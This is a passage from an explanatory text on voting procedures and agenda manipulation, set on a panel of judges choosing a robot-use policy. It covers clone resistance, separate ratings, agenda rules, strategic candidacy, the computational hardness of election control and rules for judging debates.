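Adding a well-chosen new answer can also change the result, even though adding a worse copy of A could not. Suppose someone proposes a one-year trial of free use (E). Some judges who want free use think a trial would win people over, while others think no operator would invest for just one year.

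| Number of judges | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C | E |
| 2 | E | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | E | A |
| 2 | C | E | A | B |

Every judge ranks A, B and C as before. But B beats C, C beats E and E beats A, each by 7–2. Under ranked pairs, the panel locks those results first and then has to drop A's 6–3 victory over B, so B (licences) wins. The table compares the effect of each change.

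| Answers on the list | Ranked pairs or Schulze | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A 56%, C 33%, B 11% |
| A, B, C and the fee (D) | A | A 56%, C 33%, B 11% |
| A, B, C and the trial (E) | B | B 56%, E 33%, A 11% |
| A and C only | C | C 100% |

A supporter of licences would have to know the rankings well to think of the trial, and on many panels no suitable proposal will exist. Resistance to clones therefore offers real but narrow protection.

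These results also assume that judges report their rankings honestly. If the three judges who prefer licences rank a ban first instead, the ban has five first places and wins under all three methods. Those three judges then get their second choice instead of their last, and the four supporters of free use cannot prevent this.

### Rating each answer separately

Judges could instead rate each answer on a fixed scale, without seeing the others, and the panel could choose the answer with the highest total. As long as judges keep to the scale, adding or removing an answer cannot change the order of the rest. Removing licences would no longer help the ban beat free use. Adding the trial could lead to the trial winning, but it could not help licences win.

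When judges score each answer and the highest total wins, the answer that most judges prefer can lose. Suppose five judges give licences 6 out of 10 and free use 5, while the other four give free use 10 and licences 0. Free use wins by 65 points to 30, although five of the nine judges prefer licences. Judges can also gain by exaggerating. If the five give licences 10 and free use 0, licences win by 50 to 40. The procedure therefore gives more power to the judges who are most willing to use the ends of the scale. It also means that the scores may not measure strength of preference, which weakens the argument that free use should win in the first case because strong preferences should count for more.

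Separate ratings may also be less accurate, as they were for the classifier Jev. And a judge who has just heard a debate over three answers cannot easily rate one of them independently of the others.

### Who draws up the agenda

A panel that cannot afford to compare every pair can still limit the setter with rules about the agenda.

**Random order.** When judges vote sincerely in a sequential pairwise vote on the three robot policies, the last policy to enter wins, so drawing the order by lot gives each a one-in-three chance. The chair can no longer steer the result by choosing the order, but anyone who can add an answer can change the odds. Adding the fee raises the ban's chance to 42 per cent and lowers those of free use and licences to 25 per cent each. The fee wins the remaining 8 per cent of the time, although every judge prefers free use to it. If free use is the existing policy, a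 final vote between it and the winner would at least rule out the fee.

A random order also helps against position bias if it is drawn separately for each judge. Copies of one AI model share the same bias, so if they all saw the same order, they would tend to favor the same answer.

Fixing the list of answers before the debate stops a debater from waiting to enter an answer last, and stops a setter from making a series of proposals in response to the votes. But it favours whoever knows the judges' views before the deadline and whoever decides what goes on the list. The panel also loses any better answer that comes up during the debate. The panel could allow late entries if each new answer is judged against all the others. This removes the advantage of arriving last, but not the kind of influence that the trial had.

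**Equal rights to add answers.** If every debater may add one answer, a chair can no longer get a ban by leaving out licences, because the debater for licences will put them back. But the same right also lets that debater propose the trial. Equal rights give the most power to the debater who can best predict the judges' rankings. If debaters add their answers in turn, the last one can also respond to all the others, so it would be fairer if they all submitted at the same time.

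Merging near-duplicate answers, such as the all-hours and daytime versions of free use, would prevent them from splitting the vote under plurality rule. But an organiser could misuse the power to decide what counts as a duplicate. Seven of the nine judges rank licences next to a ban, so an organiser might call both "restricting robots" and keep only one. Free use would then win 6–3 if licences stayed on the list, but lose 5–4 if the ban did. A panel could require both sponsors' consent before merging two answers. A panel that uses a clone-proof method such as ranked pairs has little need to merge answers.

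**A neutral drafter** with no stake in the result could write out all the answers in the same format, which would make it harder for a debater to claim later that "allowing robots" really means licensing them. This gives the drafter, and whoever appoints the drafter, power over the wording. The panel can limit that power by letting the drafter decide how answers are worded but not which answers are listed, and by letting each debater object to the description of its own answer. An AI drafter that is a copy of the judges may overlook the same ambiguities as they do. A standard format may also make decoys more effective, since they seem to work best when options are easy to compare.

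### Answers that matter without winning

The trial changed the result although it lost. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that almost every voting procedure is open to this kind of influence. In a 1998 draft of the article, Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton set out the conditions:

- There are at least three possible answers, and every judge ranks them without ties.
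- The procedure picks one winner from the answers that have entered, and uses only the judges' rankings of those answers.
- If all the judges rank the same entered answer first, that answer wins.

Under any such procedure, unless a single judge always decides, withdrawing a losing answer changes the winner for some rankings. If the debaters are not judges and each likes its own answer best, a losing debater can also gain by withdrawing.

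On the robot panel, licences win when the ban enters last and the judges look ahead. If the debater for the ban withdraws, free use beats licences by 6–3. The debater does better by withdrawing if it shares the ranking of the two judges in the bottom row, who prefer free use to licences.

Dutta and colleagues also asked which answers can win a sequential pairwise vote when judges look ahead and each answer's sponsor decides whether to enter it. More answers can win than with a fixed list, including every answer in the uncovered set and sometimes a few others. One of their examples has the same pattern of majorities as the robot panel with the fee. When the list was fixed, judges who looked ahead never chose the fee under this procedure. Suppose the order is the fee, the ban, licences and free use.

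1. If all four answers enter, the ban wins. It would beat free use in the last vote, and the fee and licences would not.
2. If free use withdraws, the ban would lose to licences in the last vote, and the fee would beat licences. The first vote is then in effect a choice between the fee and licences, and the fee wins by 6–3.

A sponsor of free use who prefers the fee to a ban will withdraw, and the city will adopt the fee, even though all nine judges prefer free use to the fee. The sponsor of licences could prevent this by withdrawing too, but that would bring back the ban. If that sponsor also prefers the fee to the ban, nobody has a reason to change course.

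*Strategic candidacy for multivalued voting procedures* (Eraslan and McLennan) extends the framework to procedures that can return several winners and to judges with ties in their rankings. The theorem does not apply to separate ratings, which use more than rankings, or to maximal lotteries, which do not pick a definite winner. Under maximal lotteries, withdrawing an answer that has no chance in the draw does not change the probabilities of the others. Under either procedure, a sponsor can still gain by adding an answer that does have a chance of winning.

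### Why computational difficulty is weak protection

Even if no reasonable procedure can rule out this kind of influence, a procedure might make it hard to work out which answers to add or remove. In 1992 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed judging voting rules by this difficulty. They imagined a chair who knows every voter's ranking and asked how hard it is to tell whether the chair can make a favourite win by adding or deleting a limited number of candidates. In the table, "easy" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, and "hard" means the problem is NP-hard.

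| Procedure | Adding answers | Deleting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential pairwise vote | Easy | Easy |
| Successive procedure | Hard | Hard |
| Ranked pairs | Hard | Hard |
| Schulze | Hard | Hard |

The first two rows come from Yang and the last two from Maushagen and colleagues. The successive procedure is less vulnerable here than the sequential pairwise vote, but it was more vulnerable when the setter could only change the order. Under both procedures, adding answers cannot help a favourite that comes first on the agenda. Schulze offers less protection when the chair only wants to stop an answer from winning, because the chair can quickly work out whether deleting other answers would prevent the win.

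"Hard" describes how the work grows in the worst case as lists get longer, and most panels have short lists. With four answers, a setter who wants a particular one to win has only eight lists to check. With twenty answers there are 524,288, and a computer can work out the winner for each in a reasonable time. Yang acknowledges that researchers have often solved supposedly hard election problems quickly on realistic data, and recommends experiments to test whether these control problems are hard in practice.

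Small panels are vulnerable for another reason. *Elections with Few Voters*, by Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues, studies several common rules, including plurality and the Borda count, when only a few people vote. Under every rule studied, it becomes manageable to prevent a given candidate from winning by adding or deleting others one at a time, though making a favourite win sometimes remains hard. One example is a university hiring committee with a few members and hundreds of applicants. Someone has to shorten the list before the vote, and a crafty member can remove a favourite's rivals or ask to bring an applicant back. The members also know one another well enough to predict the votes, which a setter needs to do.

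Some of the stronger claims about difficulty are also no longer supported. Yang derived several lower bounds implying that, for many of these problems, a setter could do little better than try every combination of answers. Those bounds assumed either the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, or a stronger version of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. An internal Claude model found the method, which was formalised in the proof-checking language Lean.

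The refutation does not give agenda setters a practical tool. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The NP-hardness results in the table still hold because they do not depend on the hypothesis. But neither kind of result gave much protection to a panel with a short list.

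### Choosing a rule for the debate itself

In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how a judge should decide who won when the arguments themselves are evidence. In their model, two debaters each want to win and know more than the judge. The facts limit which arguments each can make, and the judge can check any argument. Before the debate, the judge announces a rule that gives each debater's chance of winning for every possible pair of arguments.

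In one scenario, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage were followed by higher or lower productivity. One economist can point to 32 genuine examples and the other to only eight, but the politician does not know which economist has more and has time to check just four from each. Both can supply four, so the politician learns nothing when they do. The politician can learn more by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names, because the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

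A general version of this rule ranks all possible submissions at random, and the debater with the higher-ranked submission wins. If each economist submitted a single example, the one with eight to choose from would win 8/40, or 20 per cent, of the time. If each submitted a set of four, that economist would have only 70 possible submissions against the other's 35,960 and would win about 0.2 per cent of the time.

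The judge can do better still if each debater knows which arguments the other can make. The judge marks a small random share of the possible submissions, lets a marked one beat any unmarked one, and randomly picks a winner for each pair of marked ones. The stronger side will usually have many marked submissions, at least one of which beats everything the weaker side can offer. Heckett and Conitzer show that such a rule has an error rate of at most 0.0035 per cent in the case of the two economists.

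The results depend on the better side having many more arguments. In general, deciding whether a rule exists that always picks the right winner is NP-complete, although it is easy to calculate how often a given rule fails. The judge must also choose the random ranking before learning what evidence exists, because someone who could choose it afterwards could choose the winner, much as a chair does by choosing the order of votes.

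Heckett and Conitzer model only two debaters and leave debates among three or more to future work. They also assume that one side ought to win, which is doubtful when a cycle comes from conflicting values, as on the robot panel. Even on a factual question, a third debater could bring back the problem of copies. Suppose each economist submits one example, and the side with eight examples adds a second debater who can use the same eight. If the judge ranks each debater's possible submissions separately, that side has 16 of the 48 entries in the ranking, and its chance of winning rises from 20 to 33 per cent.
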